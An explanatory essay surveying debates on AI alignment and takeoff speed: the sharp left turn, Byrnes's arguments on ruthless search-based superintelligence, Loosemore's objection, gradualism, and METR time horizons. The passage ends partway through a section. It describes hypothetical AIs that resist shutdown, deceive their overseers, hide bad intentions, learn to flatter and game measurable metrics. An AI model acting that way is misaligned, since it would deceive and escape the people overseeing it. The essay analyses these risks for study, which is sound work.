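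Then one of the AIs becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. It keeps some of what it learned in training. If the staff trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, it still avoids this mistake, because wishful thinking would make almost any plan fail. But being shut down would also make almost any plan fail, so the AI is no longer willing to accept it. It tries to stay switched on, and deceives the staff when that helps.

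Soares explains this "sharp left turn" by saying that good thinking has a common core. A system can learn the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans from many different tasks, much as people can learn arithmetic by counting either apples or coins. He compares this core to a well that systems slide into once training pushes them close enough. But a system can use the same skills to pursue any goal, and he sees no equally strong pull towards the goals people want it to have.

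*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes's review of the dispute, quotes a similar argument that Yudkowsky made in 2022. When an AI has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". If it predicts that a bridge will hold and the bridge falls, training can correct whatever produced the mistake. But if it has the wrong goal and still behaves well in every test, there is no error for training to correct.

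People can correct some bad behaviour themselves, for instance by giving an AI a low score when it lies. But they can only penalise the lies they notice, whereas a false belief about bridges can cause trouble whether or not anyone is watching. The argument therefore depends on how far the lessons people teach generalise, or carry over, to situations they never tested. Some of Soares's critics think values generalise further than abilities do.

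The turn Soares describes doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He points out that humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He regards alignment as a scientific problem like others that people have solved, not as an extraordinarily hard one technically. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

The argument is difficult to test. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expects AIs to get better at giving them before they turn against their instructions. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without turning, might change his mind, but he couldn't specify those levels. He acknowledged that, as a result, people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

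### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky's main example of values failing to keep up with ability is the human species. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but it didn't make them want to do so. They had hunger, a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, which happened to lead to surviving children in their environment. They couldn't have pursued genetic fitness deliberately, because nobody had the concept.

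People now understand the concept of genetic fitness, but they still don't adopt it as their goal, and they use condoms. Soares adds that they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate its effect on their fitness instead. The abilities humans evolved on the savannah also got them to the moon, but their behaviour stopped matching what selection had favoured. Soares expects the same of an AI that fully understands what its trainers wanted.

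Byrnes reviews several objections. Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and was never a target that human desires could miss. The drives that selection produced still work, since people still like sugar and sex. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that things have gone fairly well even by the standard of fitness. Birth rates in most countries are below the 2.1 children per woman needed to replace the population, but humanity hasn't died out, most people still want children to some degree, and their descendants may settle other planets. Pope thinks evolution works too differently from AI training to tell us much about whether AI's abilities will leap or whether AI will turn against its instructions.

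Byrnes agrees with Pope on this point. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write for training an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. He thinks evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings in that code. He therefore replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago.

Ev wanted each human to pass on as many genes as possible. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives. Pain would keep them from injury, and a taste for sugar would get them to eat ripe fruit. She tested the design in prehistoric Africa, made some adjustments, and was satisfied. Then she left them alone and came back in 2025.

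Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but did not make them want fitness itself. If it had, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Instead, some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky, and some satisfy their drive to explore by playing video games indoors. Others take Ozempic because they dislike their evolved appetite, or birth control because they dislike how their reproductive systems work. This mismatch hardly mattered in the environment where humans evolved, which corresponds to an AI's test environment, but it mattered more as people gained the power to change their surroundings.

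Byrnes's point is that Ev would be surprised if people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, even though she designed every human drive herself. She might be delighted or horrified, but he thinks it's pointless to ask whether she should be pleased, since she is fictional and we can give her any purpose we like.

He traces the surprise to the human ability to come up with ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on them indefinitely. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Each discovery gives people options that Ev never tested. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point when AI can build knowledge this way in any field without human help, and he guesses that the change might take a couple of years.

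The story addresses Kraus's complaint that evolution had no engineer. But Ev leaves for 100,000 years, and AI developers can supervise their systems much more closely. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference. He still doubts that people will keep up once AIs are making the discoveries, or that pre-release tests can show how a system will respond to ideas nobody has had yet.

The story also supports a weaker conclusion than the original analogy does. Soares predicts that alignment will fall apart, while Ev's experience shows only that designers should expect surprises, some of which may be terrible. Byrnes considered in 2025 whether an AI's good motives would survive its own discoveries, and wrote that this step seems "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". Humans are a somewhat encouraging example because, as he notes, their deepest values still mostly concern other people after everything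 they have invented. But he worries about how convincing virtual friends will affect that.

### Byrnes's dilemma of imitation or search

A year later Byrnes made a much stronger claim. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) argues that unless someone invents new alignment techniques, artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. Byrnes presents the argument as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who says that nearly all the minds we know of, human and artificial, aren't like this.

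Byrnes begins with an AI that could, without help, found a company and run it successfully for years, or invent a new branch of science. A system choosing its actions at random would essentially never manage this, so something must explain how the AI finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are good enough in practice.

One is a search for outcomes, in which the system has desires about the future and looks for actions that will fulfil them. This makes it a consequentialist agent. Reinforcement learning produces such systems, and so do planning programs that predict the results of possible actions and choose the best. These methods look for whatever maximises an objective, by any means available. Byrnes says that people who worked with them before language models became dominant know from experience how readily they exploit a badly chosen objective.

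In his example, a programmer starts with the harmless judgement that it's good if the human is happy. A search needs something to maximise, so the judgement turns into a rule:

choose the action *a* for which P(the human is happy | *a*) is highest

Suppose that good company would make her happy with a probability of 0.9, and that drugging her by force would do so with a probability of 0.99. Any search that follows this rule will pick the drug. Her consent doesn't affect the choice because it isn't part of the rule. If the programmer forbids drugs, the search will pick the next-best plan, which may be one that nobody thought to forbid. In the same way, Byrnes says, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", because only lies that people catch lower the score.

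Yudkowsky had described the problem years earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until events match what its user asked for. It has a regret button, and the device strongly avoids any future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him, and that future gets a high score because the button was never pressed.

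Byrnes's other explanation is imitation. Developers can train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, and then have it do what it predicts. Byrnes believes language models get their abilities almost entirely this way, through pretraining. He thinks this is why they aren't ruthless, since the people they imitate mostly aren't. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, similarly argue that even advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

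He doesn't find this reassuring, because he still thinks imitation alone will never reach superintelligence. He expects a new method that relies on search to get there instead. If someone does find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks that will also require search, so he expects a ruthless AI in either case.

The optimist objects that people don't go far beyond their training either. Even leading experts usually take only one small step past what others have done. Byrnes answers that humanity as a whole has gone enormously far since the Stone Age, without better brains or new training data from outside. He doesn't believe that millions of language models would make comparable progress if they were sealed in a box with a virtual world and left alone for the equivalent of thousands of years.

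To make progress in the box, the models would need a reliable standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes thinks their mistakes would build on one another until the whole system produced nonsense. He argues that this standard would in effect be an objective to maximise. Over the centuries, a growing share of what the models knew would come from pursuing that objective rather than from the human writing they started with, and they would gradually lose their decency.

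### Premises a critic can deny

The argument depends on every step, and readers of the essay challenged most of them. Several asked how Byrnes knows there are only two explanations. He replied that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a reasonable guess about current research, but it is far from a proof. One reader suggested having models think for a very long time, write up their best conclusions, and train on those. Byrnes expects errors to build up, as they would in the box, and says experiments will show how far the method gets.

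A more promising objection is that an AI might learn to imitate the way people invent things, including the decency that usually comes with it. Most human inventors pursue outcomes without being ruthless. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person both before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics. But he doubts that it can learn the process of learning that changed the person, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet. Future models could prove this claim about training wrong.

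In 2026 mathematicians proved two conjectures from 1966 using a method suggested by a language model, so these models can already contribute ideas that people had missed. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who had noted a year earlier that proof-checking software can check an AI's mathematics perfectly, which is what a search needs. But if language models already get much of their ability from search, he should expect signs of ruthlessness in them too. He can avoid this conclusion only by showing that imitation still dominates, which gets harder as developers use more reinforcement learning.

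Critics also deny that search has to be ruthless. Several readers pointed to people as a counterexample. Byrnes replied that people have social instincts, which make them care about their friends and about what others think of them. He sees this as evidence that a solution probably exists, but nobody knows how to give an AI equivalent instincts, and he is trying to work that out. His argument therefore depends heavily on the words "by default", which refer to what would happen if developers built powerful search systems without solving a problem he believes they might be able to solve.

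Another reader pointed out that a planning program scores outcomes using concepts it has learned, and that these could include promise-keeping or prudence as easily as happiness. A long search may find plans that score highly on the program's learned concept of prudence without being prudent. But a planner that makes bad plans because of flaws in its model of the world will also fail at ordinary tasks. Developers therefore need to fix some of these flaws to make the system useful, and the same fixes may make its values more robust.

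The claim about dilution can also be disputed. Developers already train models to have a good character, and one reader proposed continuing this training for as long as the model keeps learning, so that good character would make up a lasting share of what it learns. The reader thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes had assumed that the objective used to select new ideas would eventually account for everything. The thought experiment doesn't require developers to use only one objective, but training for good character works only if they can recognise it in a system cleverer than themselves.

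Byrnes and one reader also disagreed about whether an AI could hide bad intentions. The reader argued that pretending to care about one's friends is exhausting and usually fails, and that developers can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect one another. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the characters in a television series and then the actors who play them. He also warned that training an AI to remove the signs of bad intentions may teach it to hide those intentions.

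When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved decently after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. These tests are much more specific than anything Soares offered in 2022, and they show how far Byrnes thinks today's models are from the systems he fears.

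### Would so clever a system see that its goal was absurd?

Many people's first reaction to these scenarios is that no superintelligence could be so stupid. Loosemore developed this reaction into an argument. He considers an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. If a person seriously proposed this, he writes, most of us would doubt their sanity, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

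He says the scenario depends on the assumption that designers store the AI's knowledge as separate statements, give it rules for reasoning from them, and write its goal as another explicit statement. It also assumes that the AI never reconsiders a conclusion, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Yet a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. Its programmers would also be telling it that the drip plan resulted from a design error. To go ahead, it would have to act as though it were infallible despite knowing that it could be wrong.

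In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, Loosemore adds that an AI able to ignore such a large contradiction would have been ignoring others throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

Loosemore proposes a different kind of mind, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single constraint decides the outcome. The idea of making people happy would be tied to everything the system knew about consent, fear and harm, and the drip plan would conflict with thousands of these ties. Nobody would need to explicitly forbid psychological manipulation, because the system would connect it with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness. Loosemore argues that no working mind built on explicit logic has reached human ability,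 while about seven billion human minds work through weak constraints.

The standard reply is that the AI may know exactly what people meant and not care. One reader of the 2015 essay pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the infallibility doctrine. According to this reader, Yudkowsky thinks the AI would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it "just won't care", because they didn't program it to want what they want. Another reader imagined programmers who write a formula, B001, that they wrongly believe captures benevolence. The AI might work out that they would have preferred a different formula, B002, but nothing in B001 gives it a reason to switch.

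The same discussion included a real example of a formula that didn't capture what its author wanted. George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, once tried to compute the best weight-loss diet for himself, and the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. The computer had correctly solved the problem he gave it, but he had left something out. His wife Anne could laugh off the recipe because a person read it before anyone acted on it.

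This reply defeats Loosemore's charge of incoherence, because an AI can have accurate beliefs, including the belief that everyone objects to its plan, and carry on without contradicting itself. But the reply doesn't show that anyone will build an AI with one explicit goal that nothing else it learns can influence. One of Loosemore's defenders said that isolating a goal like this would take extra work for no benefit. Loosemore's alternative isn't automatically safe either, because a mind can satisfy its constraints very well and still be callous if concern for other people has little weight among them. Another reader noted that some people will kill for fun.

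Language models have changed the argument since then. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates two reasons an AI might not do what someone wants. The instructions might not express what the person wants, or the AI might not be motivated to follow them. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the first with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called the story a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that expressing human values to a machine had turned out easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

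Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, and he agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of them. He also pointed out that "knows but doesn't care" originally described an AI that cares only about the exact objective its programmers wrote, not what they meant by it. Nobody writes such an objective into a language model, so defenders who apply the reply to today's systems need some version of Soares's or Byrnes's argument that training for results will eventually override what a model learned from people.

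## The argument that AI progress will stay gradual

A hidden flaw in an AI's goals would be less dangerous if the AI's abilities grew slowly, because its makers might find it while they could still correct it. Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and David Thorstad have given influential reasons to doubt that AI will leap ahead, but they expect different futures. Hanson thinks no single team will get far ahead of everyone else. Christiano expects very rapid progress without jumps. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that AI will improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

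### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate began with UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. The company plans to keep improving them in secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries at once. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Groups of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but he thought that these bursts usually ran out and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

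The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team first publicly demonstrated a computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software from the future would have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

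Hanson similarly thinks that a capable mind gets most of its ability from a large stock of knowledge and separate skills, which no single principle can replace. A team with one brilliant idea would still have to acquire the other knowledge and skills, and its rivals could copy the idea in the meantime.

He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when information leaks, which Hanson thought was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier innovations.

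Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. A computer mouse doesn't change the programmer's brain, but an AI that improved AI would be working on the system that does the thinking. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams do.

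The evidence from language models partly supports both men. One training method produces a system that can write code, draft contracts and prove theorems, which makes progress look rather lumpy. But the method works by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, and several companies have reached similar levels of ability within months of one another, much as Hanson would have expected.

But information may now be leaking more slowly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". If companies can keep their methods secret while progress speeds up, a lead of a few months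 will be worth more than it used to be.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

Christiano bases his argument on how technology usually develops. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it as the claim that anyone who can build a cool thing could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier, and that this version would still have been pretty cool.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that largely sides with Christiano, argues that most technologies tend to improve smoothly because they combine many smaller innovations. Each innovation may go abruptly from useless to working, but engineers can usually get a fairly good result with some of them missing. AI is also so valuable that companies have a strong incentive to build and sell a slightly worse version as soon as they can.

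The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before there is an AI that doubles the speed of AI research, there will be one that raises it by 50%, and before that, one that raises it by 10%. In Bostrom's account, growth speeds up at about human level. Christiano expects similar speeds after that point but much more acceleration before it. If the research problems were equally hard, his "slow" takeoff would reach superintelligence sooner than Bostrom's, because AI would start helping with them earlier.

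He proposed a test based on world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a full four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period. Doubling in 25 years, four years and one year means growth of about 3%, 19% and 100% a year, respectively. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at a rate the world economy has never approached, followed by growth about five times faster.

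MIRI replies that the slightly worse versions may not last long. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Go programs had been improving for decades, but a professional who waited for one to beat a colleague before worrying had very little time left. Chess programs spent decades within the human range, so the length of this stage varies by task.

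Christiano's argument also depends on AI becoming more useful as it becomes more capable. Fermi's pile couldn't sustain a reaction at 56 layers, even though it was only slightly smaller than the pile that worked. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a research project might likewise be of little use until it can do the rest. So far, though, companies have found plenty of uses for incomplete systems by having people do the missing parts, which supports Christiano's argument.

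His economic test could mislead in either direction. AI might transform research inside a few companies long before it changes farms, hospitals and building sites. Output could then double in a single year with no four-year doubling before it, even though AI had improved smoothly, and people who watched only the economy would have missed the warning signs.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants more than most sceptics do. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

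Even exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and doubling every two years would still take twenty. Most people who predict an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

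Real quantities sometimes grow like this for a while and then stop. The human population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 paper fitted its growth with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and should be given a low probability until someone supplies extraordinary evidence for it. He also expects AI research to get harder, as most research does. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one.

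Whether the claim is extraordinary depends partly on which historical trend one compares it with. World output over the past 10,000 years also roughly fits a hyperbola, and Christiano regards AI as the next step in that pattern. Someone who starts from that trend will see a further speed-up as ordinary. The population example is a good reason not to rely on such curves, but we can't tell from it which of them will continue.

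The argument that research gets harder is also incomplete. Thorstad cites computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But chips kept improving at about the same rate, because companies and governments put in far more labour and money. An eighteenfold increase in effort over that period is only about 7% a year. If AIs could do the research, the supply of researchers might grow much faster than that, and the pace of progress would depend on whether it grew faster than the problems got harder. Economists have tried to estimate this for AI, with mixed results.

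Another reply is that Thorstad sets a very high bar by taking the hypothesis to require machines that exceed people about as much as people exceed mice. A million copies of an AI somewhat better than the best human engineers would fall far short of this but could still be very hard to control. His paper is therefore a better answer to people who expect machines that far surpass us than to people who worry about losing control of less capable ones.

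### How often technologies jump ahead

Guns followed the ordinary pattern of gradual progress. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, early guns were worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus did more damage but fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed, and progress sped up greatly during the industrial revolution without any single jump.

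Powered flight and nuclear weapons did arrive suddenly, and the same essay gives a different reason for each. Very few people were working on flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. There are also few useful stages between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons would have been sudden even with a huge effort behind them, because a bomb with one essential part missing doesn't explode at all.

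AI Impacts, a research group, looked for more such cases. It found ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. These results show that large jumps are real but uncommon, though they can't be used to estimate the odds of a jump in a technology picked at random, because the group went looking for likely examples.

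Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts counts the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 as a jump because it cut the time to send a short message across the ocean from more than a week to less than a day. Telegraph lines had been spreading on land for over a decade by then. Gradual improvement in the technology led to a sudden change in what people could do with it once a cable crossed the ocean.

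Companies spend enormous sums on AI today, unlike on flight in 1903, so a small group is less likely to leap ahead with a better language model. This spending is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's scenario of a neglected, brain-like algorithm, which resembles early flight quite closely. Nobody knows whether intelligence has a threshold like the critical mass of a nuclear bomb.

### Do language models gain abilities abruptly?

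A few years ago, researchers thought they had seen such thresholds in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

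Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the score counts only a perfect answer. If errors are independent, then

chance of success = p^10

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
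|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step still fails about nine times in ten. Improving to 99% makes it succeed about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how close they came to the correct digits, and the sudden jump in performance became a steady climb. They also found that over 90% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

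This explained much of the abruptness, but not all of it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their errors in predicting text fell below a certain point, even when the researchers used smoother scores.

Many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and a burglar who gets through nine locks out of ten steals nothing. If the burglar's chance of getting through all ten rises from 11% to 90%, that is a real jump in danger, even if success on each lock improves gradually. Researchers who track the individual steps do have a better chance of seeing the jump coming.

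The formula also assumes that a model can't repair its mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, notices every failure and tries once more. Its accuracy on each step rises to 96%, and its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 66%. Smooth progress on individual steps can therefore produce sudden progress on whole tasks, and anyone who forecasts from the steps has to know which skill models will gain next.

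### Time horizons

The most widely used record of recent progress avoids some of this trouble by measuring tasks in human working time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), a team at METR, introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours.

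METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. Each model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted these results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

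The pace has since increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that companies' large expansion of reinforcement learning would make progress much faster, but there were no very large jumps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but only where the answers were easy to check.

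A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. This looks most like the progress Christiano describes, which keeps getting faster without any single model leaping far ahead of the trend. It fits poorly with Thorstad's argument, because the percentage rate of growth has itself risen, although a few years of this is far short of the sustained growth he doubted.

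METR's time horizons are less certain than their upward trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

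The time a task takes a human is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent speed-up more impressive, because it came after the best models had passed 30 minutes.

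The trend is also much weaker evidence about work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that one model's designs had reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Progress on such tasks may be just as steady, but there are too few such tasks to tell. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

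### A smooth trend that was still hard to forecast

If progress is continuous, it should be fairly easy to forecast. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her guess to 24 to allow for recent acceleration. Within two months, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of about 5 to 66 hours, but the results in November showed that she was right to revise her forecast.

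Her experience doesn't count against Christiano, but it is a warning to gradualists who take "gradual" to mean "slow". Although it is only one forecast, it also weakens the practical argument for gradualism that people will know roughly what is coming. Even if progress never jumps, a small error in the estimated doubling time grows into a large error in the forecast.

### What gradualness buys

Some writers now doubt that the question of whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden deserves so much attention. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. He is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

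There is a good case for his doubt, because people's ability to respond matters as much as how fast AI improves. Suppose a government takes two years to write and pass a law on AI. If the length of the longest task an AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow steadily by about a hundredfold in that time, from about 40 hours (a working week) to about 4,000 hours (roughly two years of full-time work). If AI keeps accelerating AI research, this growth could take even less time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

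A gradual takeoff can also end badly without surprising anyone. The philosopher William MacAskill has described Christiano's own worry as many AIs, each somewhat out of line with human interests, slowly gaining power. They pursue what people can measure. For example, an AI that runs a hospital might shorten waiting times by discouraging the sickest patients from coming, and the figures would look better every year.

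Still, gradual progress can give developers early warning. If abilities come in weaker versions first, dangerous ones should too. An AI that is bad at deceiving people will try it before an AI that is good at it, so developers have a chance to catch the attempt and learn from it. A sudden jump would remove that chance. The benefit depends on developers studying what they catch, and not simply training the next model to hide its deception better.

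The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will keep this chance for longer than the trends suggest. He predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, the jobs would not change suddenly, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody knows how to specify. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship new versions somewhat faster, but he sees no clear evidence that users get much better software, and the teams still need engineers.

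His prediction fits the poor results on judgement tasks, though it would be less convincing if models kept improving at them. Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. He wants regulators to focus on fully closed loops, in which AI builds its successors without such checks. On this view, progress stays gradual partly because people choose to remain involved, but a company that expected to win a race by removing them would have a reason to do so.

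## The argument that trained systems have broad but limited intuitions

Older accounts of dangerous AI usually describe a machine whose makers give it one goal, and which learns everything else only as a means to that goal. Companies now build AI in nearly the opposite order. A language model learns a good deal from human writing about what people mean and want before anyone trains it to complete tasks.

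Some researchers think a single-minded machine is unlikely because they expect trained systems to have intuitions, which are patterns of judgement that a system learns from its training data and applies without an explicit rule. These intuitions would be broad but limited, both in the situations they cover and in how strongly they favour any one goal.

### How prediction teaches a model about people

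Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but good predictions often depend on human norms. Suppose a story describes a woman who comes home and finds her brother reading her diary. If the next sentence begins "She was", "furious" is much more likely than "delighted". But if she had been missing for a week and he was looking for clues, she might be grateful. No simple rule about diaries covers both stories. To predict well across millions of such passages, a model needs internal states that track things like privacy and motive, even though nobody specified them.

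In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) points out that human writing is full of people discussing their values, so a model learns about those values largely as a by-product of learning about everything else. One reader of Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* lists sources such as court rulings and millions of personal anecdotes with other people's reactions attached. The reader thinks AI developers supply a far more detailed specification than Ev, the demigod in Byrnes's story, who gave her humans only a few crude drives.

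Later training can then draw on what the model already represents. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then use reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that score well. The reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the simplest case, that layer computes

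score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the h's are the numbers in the language model's internal description of an answer, and the w's are the weights the layer has to learn. If a model has 100 billion weights and describes each answer with 10,000 numbers, the new layer adds only a ten-millionth to the total. A layer that small couldn't work out from scratch what cruelty is. It can score cruel answers low only if the language model already represents cruelty in some usable form.

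In notes to a podcast interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes more direct evidence. Researchers compare a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. They can use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait, though it doesn't explain the model's whole conception of something as complicated as evil.

The same process also reproduces human faults. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer flattering ones, the reward model will learn to score flattery highly, and the main model will learn to flatter.

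### Is judging easier than doing?

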